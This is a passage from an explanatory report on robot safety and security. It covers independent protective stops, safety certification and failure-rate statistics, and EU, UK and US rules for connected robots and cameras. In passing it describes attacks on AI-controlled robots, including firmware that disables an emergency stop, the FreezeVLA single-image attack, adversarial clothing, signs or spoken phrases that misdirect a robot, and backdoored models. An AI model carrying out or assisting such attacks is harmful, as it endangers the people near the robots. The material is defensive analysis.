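All these limits work only if an attack on the robot leaves them intact. The Yarbo button did not meet that condition, and neither did an older design with a separate safety computer. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10276* describes a robot whose safety controller still had its default password, which was easy to find in manuals. An attacker could load an altered program that disabled the emergency stop for nearby objects. The robot would still navigate normally, so people probably wouldn't notice the change until it failed to stop for someone.

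Separate hardware therefore does not guarantee independence. If the model's control and the safety stop each fail once in 1,000 hazardous moments, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. If one tenth of the failures have a shared cause, such as a common power supply, both fail together about once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. If the two share a password, the safety stop may add almost no protection against an intruder, because someone who has broken into the model's control already has what they need to break into the stop.

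Sharing a sensor has the same effect. A filter that locates people with the same camera as the model will work from the same false picture, and may steer the arm away from an empty spot and into a person. Makers also have a reason to share a computer, because filters like X-Safe need a lot of computation. X-Safe's simulated tests ran on a high-end graphics card, and a maker would naturally want to run the model and the filter on the same card. An intruder with root access to that computer could switch the filter off.

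A more independent design has its own scanner, a small controller with no network connection, and a switch that cuts power to the motors. This circuit can't respond as subtly as the X-Safe filter, so a maker may want both, with the filter handling everyday near-misses and the circuit handling a compromised computer. The stop command in an operator's app, as on the Vision 60, is a poor substitute for the circuit because an attacker on the network may be able to lock the operator out.

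### When stopping hurts somebody

Cutting the power makes a wheeled robot on a level floor safe fairly quickly, but a humanoid stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so it falls without power. If a 40 kg robot's centre of mass drops half a metre, the fall releases about 200 joules, as much as a 10 kg weight dropped from two metres. Locking the joints does not solve the problem, because a rigid humanoid can also topple.

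The robot could halt and crouch first. If that took 1.5 seconds instead of 0.3, the separation distance in the earlier example would grow from 0.89 to about 3.4 metres, more than most homes have to spare. The balancing software would also have to keep running during the stop, so an attacker who controlled that software could interfere with the stop. The safety function would therefore have to include a trustworthy way of balancing, which is much harder to check than a switch.

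Stopping can be the wrong response even for a machine that cannot fall over. When the Yarbo mower was on Hollister's chest, cutting its power would have left it there, and he needed it to reverse. Stopping a gripper that has closed on somebody's fingers could likewise leave them trapped, so its designers have to decide in advance whether it should hold still or let go when stopped.

### Harm without a collision

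Like a speed cap, a safety filter would not prevent the bleach drink in RoboSpoof, because the arm can satisfy the filter's barrier condition at every moment while it pours. Ma and colleagues describe this as the safe execution of an unsafe goal, and conclude that checks on motor control cannot correct a mistake made at a higher level of the system.

In principle the designer could write a barrier against pouring bleach into a cup, with a margin that reaches zero when the bleach is about to enter. The filter would then have to identify what is in the bottle, usually from a camera and a model, which are the parts it is meant to guard against. Current models are poor at this kind of recognition. Tabbara and colleagues tested 11 of them on whether a picture showed a robot breaking a rule about objects it had to leave alone. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56% of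 the violations.

A stricter rule needs less judgement. The robot could refuse to pour from any container unless a reader in its gripper finds a tag that marks the contents as food. It would then refuse to pour from an untagged bottle of bleach, however persuasive the order or the false picture. The rule would also block every untagged bottle of water, and somebody who refilled a tagged juice bottle with bleach would still get past it.

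## What a safety certificate states and how learned models strain it

A buyer can't easily check whether a robot's protective stop will work when somebody needs it, so many buyers look for a certificate. Certification means that an independent body has examined a product and confirmed in writing that it meets a stated standard. It is one form of conformity assessment, which covers any way of showing that a product meets stated requirements. Buyers can easily mistake other kinds of evidence for certification.

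| Evidence | Who produces it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | An independent body | A named version meets a named standard for a stated use |
| Declaration | The maker | The maker takes responsibility for the claim that the product meets the requirements |
| Penetration test | Security testers | These testers could or could not break in with the time and access they had |
| Benchmark score | Researchers or the maker | A model performed this well on a fixed set of tasks |

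*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring how often an AI system takes an unsafe action and whether a person can interrupt it. It offers these measurements as evidence for a safety analysis, not as a safety standard, so benchmark scores of this kind are not safety certificates.

### Version, use, hazards and standard

Suppose a packing robot's protective stop is certified for software version 4.2, on a level indoor floor, among trained adults. The certificate doesn't cover version 4.3, or the same robot in a shop full of children. It covers only the hazards its standard addresses, so the robot may still leak its video.

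One robot can therefore need several certificates. At a Berlin electronics fair in September 2026, the testing company TÜV Rheinland gave the AGIBOT A3 Ultra a certificate for radio equipment and others for electrical, mechanical and functional safety, according to China Money Network's *TÜV Rheinland Certifies Multiple Robot Products at IFA 2026* (2026). Earlier AGIBOT models were tested separately. A seller who advertises "a certified robot" could mean any of these certificates.

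### From a hazard to a permitted failure rate

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. For example, a protective stop has to detect a person and halt a robot arm every time, whereas rubber padding on the arm protects people without having to do anything. The basic standard is IEC 61508, which *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) describes as applicable to all kinds of industry.

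Engineers start with a hazard analysis, which lists what could hurt somebody, how badly and how often. They then reduce the risk in a fixed order, first by making the design safer, then by adding guards and protective devices, and finally by warning users.

The reliability a stop needs depends on the risk that the design leaves. Suppose people approach a packing robot so often that a broken stop would soon lead to a collision, every collision injures somebody, and the owner will tolerate one injury in 200 years of operation. The stop may then fail dangerously at most this often:

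1 / (200 × 8,766 hours) ≈ 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour

A dangerous failure is one that leaves the stop unable to act. A stop that halts the robot for no reason has also failed, but safely. If a lighter arm meant that only one collision in ten hurt anyone, instead of every collision, the stop could fail dangerously ten times as often for the same number of injuries.

Standards sort the permitted rates into bands. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SIL), and ISO 13849, a standard for machinery, has performance levels from a to e. The stop on the heavier arm needs SIL 2 or performance level d, which both mean less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

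### Three million hours without a failure

A maker might try to demonstrate such a rate by running the robot and waiting. If failures arrive at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, the maker has to run the test until that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a failure rate of one per million hours, T is about 3 million hours. The hours in the table come from *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015).

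| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | Below 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | Below 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | Below 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 years |

An annex to IEC 61508 generally asks for ten times as many hours, because it counts from the stricter end of each band.

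A fleet of 1,000 robots could log 3 million hours in 125 days, but many short runs are not equivalent to one long one. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) gives the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If a thousand copies were started on 1 March 2016, each would run for 35,040 hours without a fault, and then all of them would fail on 29 February 2020.

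Daniels and Tudor reject failure rates for most software. The statistics assume that a program is equally likely to succeed every time it runs, but its chances can change with its stored data and its surroundings. Ladkin accepts the statistics under strict conditions. A robot's future inputs must follow the same distribution as its test inputs, and somebody must have noticed every failure. The second condition is hard to meet because a robot can overlook a person who happens to step aside, which may leave no sign that anything went wrong. Hidden dependencies are another problem. Ladkin describes a developer who assured assessors that a program did not rely on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

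Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, had concluded in 1993 that statistical methods could not establish the reliability of such software. Certifiers therefore also look at how engineers specified, reviewed and checked a program. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) sets out a theory of why this can work. Software without dangerous faults never fails dangerously, however long it runs, so:

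P(no dangerous failure) ≥ P(no dangerous faults)

If careful engineering makes assessors 99% confident that a short program for stopping a machine has no dangerous faults, they don't need to run it for 340 years. The theory doesn't make that 99% easy to justify, and nobody knows how to justify it for a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers.

### An opponent who picks the worst input

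A failure rate depends on how often a bad input turns up by chance. Suppose a person detector fails on one scene in 100 million and processes 50 new scenes an hour. It fails about once in 2 million hours, which is good enough for SIL 2. An attacker who learns what such a scene looks like can recreate it on every visit. More testing would not reveal the problem, because the failure rate in ordinary use is low.

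Ladkin similarly argues that if software has a hidden maintenance mode, a malicious insider who knows the inputs that activate it could make the software fail almost continually.

An attack may also stop a robot from responding while its camera, model and controller all keep running, which leaves nothing for a fault detector to find. The Robot Report's *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026), an article sponsored by the security company VicOne, describes an attack called FreezeVLA, in which a single picture made a robot unresponsive to later instructions.

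IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control systems, defines its levels by the attacker's means and skill rather than by a failure rate.

| Security level | What the product should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Accidental or casual misuse |
| 2 | A deliberate attack with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | Sophisticated means, moderate resources, knowledge of industrial systems and moderate motivation |
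| 4 | Sophisticated means, extensive resources, knowledge of industrial systems and high motivation |

In October 2026 Techman Robot (2026) announced that it had been certified to security level 2 after an assessment by the testing company DEKRA. This certification offers some reassurance about an intruder with general skills, but not about a well-funded specialist team. Once somebody publishes a tool that exploits a flaw, or an AI agent can find the flaw, an attack that used to need a specialist may need only general skills.

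Such a certificate also leaves out most attacks on the model itself. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published identically in India as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), refers makers to IEC 62443 and similar standards for inputs that break software, such as a message too long for the memory set aside for it. It describes the existing standards as insufficient for inputs that lead a model to a wrong answer while its software runs normally, such as an adversarial shirt.

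### Training data in place of a specification

Testers can check an ordinary protective stop against its specification, such as "halt if anything comes within 0.89 metres". A learned person detector has training pictures instead of a specification. Nobody can identify the part of the network that handles people carrying boxes, and pictures added to reduce one danger may affect how the model handles another.

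TR 5469 suggests using the hazard analysis to decide what data the model needs. For the hazard "the arm hits a person", the maker would check four things:

1. The data include people near the arm.
2. They cover the reasonable variations, such as people who are crouching or partly hidden.
3. There are enough varied examples of each.
4. The model's answers stay the same under expected changes, such as dimmer light.

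Even then, the report warns, training may not produce the intended behaviour.

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, while Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently. Deep-learning models are more likely to belong to Class II or III, and today's VLAs probably belong to Class III. The report's example scheme allows a Class III model only where the model is not part of a safety function and cannot affect one. In practice, that means certifying a simple safety function around the model.

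TR 5469 sets no requirements. Part 1 of its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, would set them, according to the German standards body DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*. The British standards body BSI's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 will contain examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

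### Conditions that nobody tested

A model's test results apply to its later use only if the conditions are similar to those in the test. Conditions in a warehouse can change when workers get new uniforms, lamps are replaced or low winter sun comes through a door. TR 5469 suggests adding a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs and hands control to a simpler backup system. The monitor can't just use the model's own confidence score, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

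UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that began with self-driving cars, requires the maker to provide a safety case. This is a structured argument that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns the overall argument to UL 4600 and narrower roles to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from a function that works as designed but is inadequate, such as a working camera that cannot see through fog.

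A safety case for the packing robot might include the claim that it will not hit anyone in aisle 5, because its scanner detects everyone over a metre tall and only adults can enter. Tests support the first assumption, and a lock on the door supports the second. If the warehouse holds a family day and small children can enter, the argument fails, although the robot has not changed. UL 4600 therefore calls for the maker to keep measuring, during use, whether the assumptions still hold. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) likewise stresses that safety arguments about a learned part are meaningful only in the context of the whole system and its surroundings.

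A safety case handles unfamiliar conditions better than a fixed list of tests, but it covers only the dangers someone has thought of. If neither the maker nor the assessor has considered a magnet hidden under a parcel label, the safety case can omit that danger and still look complete.

### Updates that change the certified robot

Daniels and Tudor point out that a reliability claim from testing is valid only for the tested version on the same hardware. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 robots receives a new model every month. The fleet runs each version for about 730,000 hours in total, so even a month without a failure supports only a claim that the failure rate is below about 4 per million hours. The maker would need about 4,100 robots to support a claim of 1 per million hours before the next update.

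TR 5469 advises planning from the start of design how updates will be assessed. Its scheme allows a model to keep learning during use only if the model cannot affect a safety function. Any other model must stay fixed during use, but an owner who never updates the certified version is left with its known security flaws.

*ARC-2* (2026) proposes continuous compliance, based on managing the differences between versions. This should be easier for ordinary software than for a neural network, because an engineer can often trace which functions a changed line affects. Retraining can alter every number in a network, so it is much harder to show that anything has stayed the same.

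If the protective stop has its own controller and software, the maker can update the model every week without changing the certified part. Every assumption behind the certificate must then hold whatever the model does. For example, a stopping distance calculated for an arm moving at 1 m/s is valid only if the certified controller also enforces that speed limit.

### Certified limits and the bottle of bleach

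Many engineers would certify those limits but not the model. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) argues that industrial VLAs must work behind certified safety mechanisms, because a misread instruction could send the arm into somebody's workspace. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) says that a VLA does not represent what its action will cause and cannot abstain, so the paper treats the VLA's output as a proposal. The World Economic Forum article calls for hardware limits and mechanical overrides that operate independently of the AI's decisions.

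This works well for collisions, because a scanner can measure the distance to an object without identifying it. It works less well once the protective system itself contains AI. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that turns written safety rules into automatic checks and runs them on two parallel computers, aiming for performance level d. The second computer helps if the first breaks, but if both run the same detector, they will probably overlook the same person. Even separately written programs can share weaknesses. Daniels and Tudor cite a 1986 experiment in which such programs failed together substantially more often than expected.

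Others object that fixed limits cannot deal with dangers that depend on what an object is or what is happening around it. In Control Engineering's *How to create a physical AI security, safety framework*, safety engineer Sunil Doddi recommends IEC 61508 as a starting point but considers fixed responses insufficient in changing surroundings. Doddi mentions a robot that became highly unstable because its programmers had instructed it to stay stable no matter what. TR 5469 also acknowledges that a supervising function is sometimes not feasible, and that simple limits can restrict a model so much that using it has no benefit. *HazardArena* (2026) treats "semantic safety" in VLAs, which concerns the meaning of objects and actions, as a separate subject for testing.

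Limits on speed and force cannot stop a café robot from serving bleach instead of juice, so a certificate that covered poisoning would have to include the robot's recogniser in the safety function. Suppose somebody leaves bleach among the juice once in 1,000 hours, and the arm pours it unless the recogniser detects it. To keep poisoned drinks to at most one per million hours, the recogniser may miss at most one bleach bottle in 1,000. By Ladkin's figures, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a miss, or 50 hours at one trial a minute. This is far less than the 3 million hours needed to test the hourly rate directly, because bleach is present in every trial.

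The harder part is choosing 3,000 trials that represent real kitchens, with labels turned away, unfamiliar brands and bleach in unmarked jugs. A poisoner can also invalidate the calculation by filling a juice bottle with bleach, because a recogniser that relies on the bottle's appearance will miss it every time. Even without a poisoner, current models probably fall far short of the required accuracy, judging by how many broken rules they missed in tests by Tabbara and colleagues.

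Certifying only the limits does not remove the bleach hazard, as critics say, but neither would certifying the recogniser. The café would do better to lock the bleach away and supply the arm from sealed juice containers in fixed positions, following the old rule of making the design safer first. This arrangement would not work for a home robot that handles whatever it finds, so for now the robot's certificate should state plainly that it does not cover poisoning.

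## Laws and standards that the devices must meet

Device makers must follow the law in every market where they sell, whether or not buyers choose to ask for a certificate. As of December 2026, some laws on attacks against physical AI are in force, while others start to apply in 2027 or 2028. Standards are voluntary, but following one is often the easiest way to show that a product meets the law.

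| Rule | Main subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK consumer device law | Default passwords, flaw reports, stated update period | In force |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | Some uses of face recognition | In force |
| EU radio equipment rules | Networks, personal data, fraud | In force |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Flaws that attackers are exploiting, severe incidents | In force |
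| US Covered List | New models from named camera makers, new foreign-made mobile robots | In force |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Safety of machines, including against tampering | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk biometrics | Remote face recognition | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, other duties | Secure design, updates | Applies from 11 December 2027 |
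| EU requirements for high-risk AI in machinery | AI that performs safety functions | Must apply by 2 August 2028 |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots | Voluntary |
| ISO 25785-1 | Robots that must balance | Voluntary, in preparation |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | Consumer devices | Voluntary, delayed |

### Radios, flaw reports and updates in the EU

Most connected cameras and robots contain a radio, so the EU's Radio Equipment Directive covers them. Since 1 August 2025, radio equipment that can connect to the internet must not harm the network or misuse its resources, as the devices in the Mirai botnet did. It must also protect personal data, and equipment that transfers money must protect against fraud. Makers can show compliance by following the EN 18031 standards, but the European Commission attached restrictions to them. For example, if a product lets the owner leave the password unset,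 its maker cannot rely on the standards alone and needs an outside assessment.

A camera connected only by cable falls outside these rules, although a botnet could use it too. The Cyber Resilience Act closes this gap because it covers nearly all connected hardware and software. Its first major duty for makers, reporting exploited flaws, took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) sets out the deadlines. A maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available, so this deadline never arrives if the maker doesn't produce one.

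The duty to report a flaw applies only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the owner's permission. The Edimax camera flaw would have qualified because botnets were exploiting it, but the Yarbo lawnmower demonstration would not have triggered the duty because a researcher carried it out on a volunteer.

The act's other duties start on 11 December 2027. Products must then go on sale without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings, and makers must provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. These duties would apply to many of the faults described in earlier sections, such as motor commands that need no login. Home security cameras and biometric door readers need an outside assessment unless their makers fully apply suitable standards. This rule doesn't cover robots, so their makers can usually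 assess cybersecurity themselves, even though a robot can do more physical damage than a home camera.

### Machines that must withstand an attacker

On 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive that contained little about attackers. It covers most machines with powered moving parts. Makers must protect software and data that safety depends on against accidental or intentional corruption. Where the risks call for it, control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could lead to a hazard. For example, an intruder might load an altered program to disable a protective stop.

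The machine must also collect evidence of any change to its software, authorised or not. This would help investigators tell an attack from a fault, unless an intruder with root access could erase the evidence. Once somebody has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. Makris described a stop button on the Yarbo mower that an attacker can release over the internet, which would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

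It is less clear which attacks count as "reasonably foreseeable". A Bluetooth takeover of a humanoid surely does, since researchers have published two, but a magnet hidden under a parcel label is more debatable. A planned standard, prEN 50742, should help makers interpret the rule on corruption, but IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, reported that it was running late. In January 2026, industry groups asked to postpone the cybersecurity requirements until December 2027 in CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026). The EU amended the regulation in July but did not change the starting date, and Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*, published in November, still gives January 2027.

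The regulation excludes household appliances that the radio or low-voltage rules already cover, such as robot vacuums. The Commission's guide to the old directive did not apply a similar exclusion to garden machinery, so the regulation probably covers robot lawnmowers. It also excludes machines specially designed for the police or the military.

Makers can assess most machines themselves, but they need an outside body to do it if a safety function relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The regulation does not define this phrase, which might or might not cover a person detector that was trained in the factory and does not change after sale. The detector's maker has an incentive to argue that it does not, since that would avoid the outside assessment.

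### The AI Act's new dates

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans a few uses and imposes stricter duties on those it classes as high-risk. Since February 2025, it has banned building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet or security cameras. Police may use live face recognition in public places only in certain cases, such as a search for a missing person.

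The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the AI Act itself, including some biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

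The amendment also changed how the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation apply to a robot with a high-risk AI safety component. Both would have applied in full, but now only a few provisions of the AI Act apply to that component, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, the machine's maker must follow the Machinery Regulation's existing rules. These include general rules on safety and tampering, and a few for autonomous machines with "self-evolving" behaviour. Their control systems must keep them within their defined task and movement space and allow correction at all times, and software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions, which must be kept for a year. AI counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, as with a detector that slows a robot when somebody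 enters the aisle. AI that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient, such as a detector that only counts boxes, is not a safety component.

The classification of face recognition depends on how the system is used. The high-risk category covers "remote" identification, in which a system identifies people without their active involvement, typically from a distance. This includes a robot that scans passers-by, but not a door that compares a face only with the cardholder's template. A door that compares a face with the templates of all 5,000 employees is harder to classify, but it probably falls outside the category too, because employees take part by stepping up to the camera.

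The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and adversarial examples. Under the July amendment, a system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. That should save makers from doing the same work twice, but they still have to show the level of protection that the AI Act requires. The AI Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness remain separate. Two competent people must normally confirm a remote face recognition match before anybody acts on it.

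### Standards for arms and humanoids

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for robot makers and another for companies that install robots. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity, but only as far as it affects safety. Makers and installers must consider whether unauthorised access could create a danger and, if so, take measures against it. These requirements are much narrower than the IEC 62443 standards and their security levels. For example, a leak of a robot's video would not normally matter under ISO 10218 because it injures nobody. The standard also does not cover consumer and service robots, such as robot lawnmowers and kitchen helpers.

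A humanoid robot in a factory falls over if a protective stop cuts its power. ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. Work on it began in 2025, and it is apparently still a draft. Makers can already certify a humanoid's battery or radio, but they cannot yet claim that the robot meets a finished international standard for stopping without falling on someone.

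### Passwords in the UK

The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 is shorter and simpler than the EU's laws. Since 29 April 2024, makers of connected consumer devices may not use the same default password on every unit. They must publish a way to report flaws and state how long they will provide security updates, but the law sets no minimum period.

The password rule addresses the weakness that Mirai exploited. It probably would not have covered UniPwn, because the rule excludes cryptographic keys and the robots shared a key. It also does not cover the Shark vacuum flaw, which was in the cloud's access checks. The EU's Machinery Regulation will also apply in Northern Ireland, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly paper.

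### Named camera makers and foreign robots in the US

US restrictions depend largely on who made a device or where it was made. Since 2019 a law known as Section 889 has barred federal agencies from buying certain video surveillance equipment from the Chinese companies Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera. Since 2020 it has also barred agencies from contracting with companies that use such equipment.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) restricts sales in the wider market. Most electronic devices need its authorisation before anybody can import or sell them in the US, and new equipment on its Covered List cannot get it. The list includes surveillance cameras from the same three companies, when sold for certain security purposes. A 2025 order also lets the FCC stop sales of listed equipment that it has already authorised, according to Mondaq's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Made Drones and Critical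 Components to the Covered List*.

On 28 July 2026 the FCC added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices", meaning mobile robots such as humanoids and robot dogs, to its Covered List. According to FCC (2026), the listing blocks only new models. Shops can still sell authorised models, owners can keep using them, and the federal government's own purchases are not affected. The Department of War can approve exceptions. The listing covers robots above 4.4 pounds (2 kg) and excludes medical devices and fixed industrial robots, according to Intertek's *FCC Expands the Covered List for Foreign-Produced Robotic Devices* (2026).

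Unlike the listing for cameras, this one names no company or country. According to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), coverage depends on where and how a robot is produced. Conventus Law explains that a robot is "foreign" if it does not qualify as a domestic product under the government's Buy American rules, which also consider where the parts come from. The listing therefore covers a German robot as well as one that an American company builds in Taiwan.

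The US also has a voluntary label for consumer devices, the Cyber Trust Mark. The FCC set up the programme in 2024, but UL Solutions, the company in charge of it, withdrew in December 2025 before any product carried the mark. Since the programme is voluntary, buyers can infer little about a camera's security from a missing label.

### Does banning suppliers by country reduce risk?

The case for a ban mixes three different worries. A maker may intend to harm its customers, a government may be able to force an honest maker to help it, or the maker may have built an insecure product.

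A ban deals best with the first two. Testing today's firmware cannot reveal what a future update will contain, and a maker that signs its own updates can send a hostile one to all its robots at once. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and rules from 2021 require makers to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, even if nobody has exploited them. Neither these powers nor Unitree's disputed telemetry shows that the government has ever used a robot maker in this way. But a hospital or power station might reasonably decline to rely on the good intentions of a supplier that may be unable to refuse a government order.

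A ban does little about poor engineering, which explains most of the takeovers described earlier. The companies behind the Shark vacuums, the Verkada cameras and the Vision 60 robot are American. FCC authorisation mainly concerns radio emissions, so a domestic robot can get it even if its motor commands require no login.

A ban on foreign robots can increase the number of robots a company can expect to lose. Suppose a company runs 1,000 foreign robots. Each year there is a 1% chance that a foreign government seizes the whole fleet, and criminals take over 3% of the robots one at a time. The expected loss is 10 robots a year from seizure and 30 from criminals, or 40 in total. A ban removes the risk of seizure, but if the replacement robots come from a less experienced maker and criminals take over 5% of them, the expected loss rises to 50. The ban may still make the worst year much less bad,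 because the foreign fleet could be lost all at once, perhaps during a war. That advantage disappears if the replacement robots all share one key and so could also be lost all at once.

The July listing fits the government-power argument only loosely. Quartz (2026) describes it as targeting China, but it also blocks new robots from allied countries. A Chinese-owned company whose robot qualified as a domestic product would apparently be exempt, even though its parent would still be subject to Chinese law. The FCC's stated reasons include dependence on foreign supply chains, and the listing makes more sense as a way to build up American production than as a security test.

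Restrictions on software updates could make existing robots less secure. According to Nemko, a testing company, a temporary waiver lets makers send routine updates to robots that the FCC has already authorised, but it expires on 1 January 2029. If nobody extends it, owners may be left with known flaws that the maker could have fixed.

A ban on suppliers under a hostile government's control is probably worthwhile for critical sites, but rules that apply to every maker would do more than a ban to protect ordinary homes and warehouses. If a robot works without the maker's cloud and installs updates only when its owner agrees, there is less for a government to demand from the maker or for a criminal to steal.

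### A patrol robot sold in 2027

Suppose a maker first sells a wheeled patrol robot in the EU in March 2027. A private security company uses it in a shopping centre, where the robot compares visitors' faces with a list of known shoplifters and stops when somebody steps in front of it.

| Part of the robot | Main law | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes, protective stop and their software | Machinery Regulation | The maker, or an outside body if a safety function uses "self-evolving" machine learning |
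| Radio link, network access and stored personal data | Radio Equipment Directive | The maker if it can rely fully on the harmonised standards, otherwise an outside body |
| Flaws that attackers exploit after the sale | Cyber Resilience Act | The maker reports them, with no assessment before sale |
| Face recogniser | AI Act | Nobody under the high-risk rules, because the model went on sale before they apply |
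| Use of visitors' faces | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The security company, under the supervision of a data protection authority |

The fourth row follows from the July amendment. If the maker lawfully sells one unit before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives makers a reason to launch early and change little. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. The Cyber Resilience Act is stricter because it applies to each unit. A robot that the maker first supplies in January 2028 must meet that act in full, even if the model dates from March 2027.

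If the first sale were in January 2028 instead, the recogniser would have to meet the high-risk requirements. The maker would need an outside assessment unless suitable harmonised standards existed by then. A version specially designed for the police would fall outside the Machinery Regulation, but the AI Act would restrict police use of its face recognition.

The GDPR may be the biggest obstacle to the product. The security company would process the faces of everybody who walks past, and it could hardly get explicit consent from each of them. It would need another legal exception, and few suit a private company looking for shoplifters. It would probably also have to assess the risks to visitors' privacy first.

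None of the product laws gives testers a list of attacks to try on this robot. Software takeover and data theft get the most attention, since the radio standards deal with logins, updates and stored data. An attack that makes the robot hit somebody falls under the Machinery Regulation, whether the attacker uses a laser, a printed pattern or a false message. But the maker decides which of these attacks are reasonably foreseeable, and in most cases no outside body checks that decision before the robot goes on sale.

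For the version first sold in March 2027, no product rule specifically requires anyone to test whether:

- a patterned shirt hides a thief from the patrol
- a mask or an identical twin fools the face recogniser
- a sign or a spoken phrase sends the robot to the wrong end of the building
- the robot refuses a guard's order to block an emergency exit
- the model contains a backdoor from one of the maker's suppliers.

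Some of these could create a physical hazard, and the maker would then have to consider them in its risk assessment. A shirt that hides a thief from the robot usually wouldn't create such a hazard. If the security company wants evidence that the robot can detect someone who is trying not to be seen, it will have to ask for a test of this in the purchase contract.
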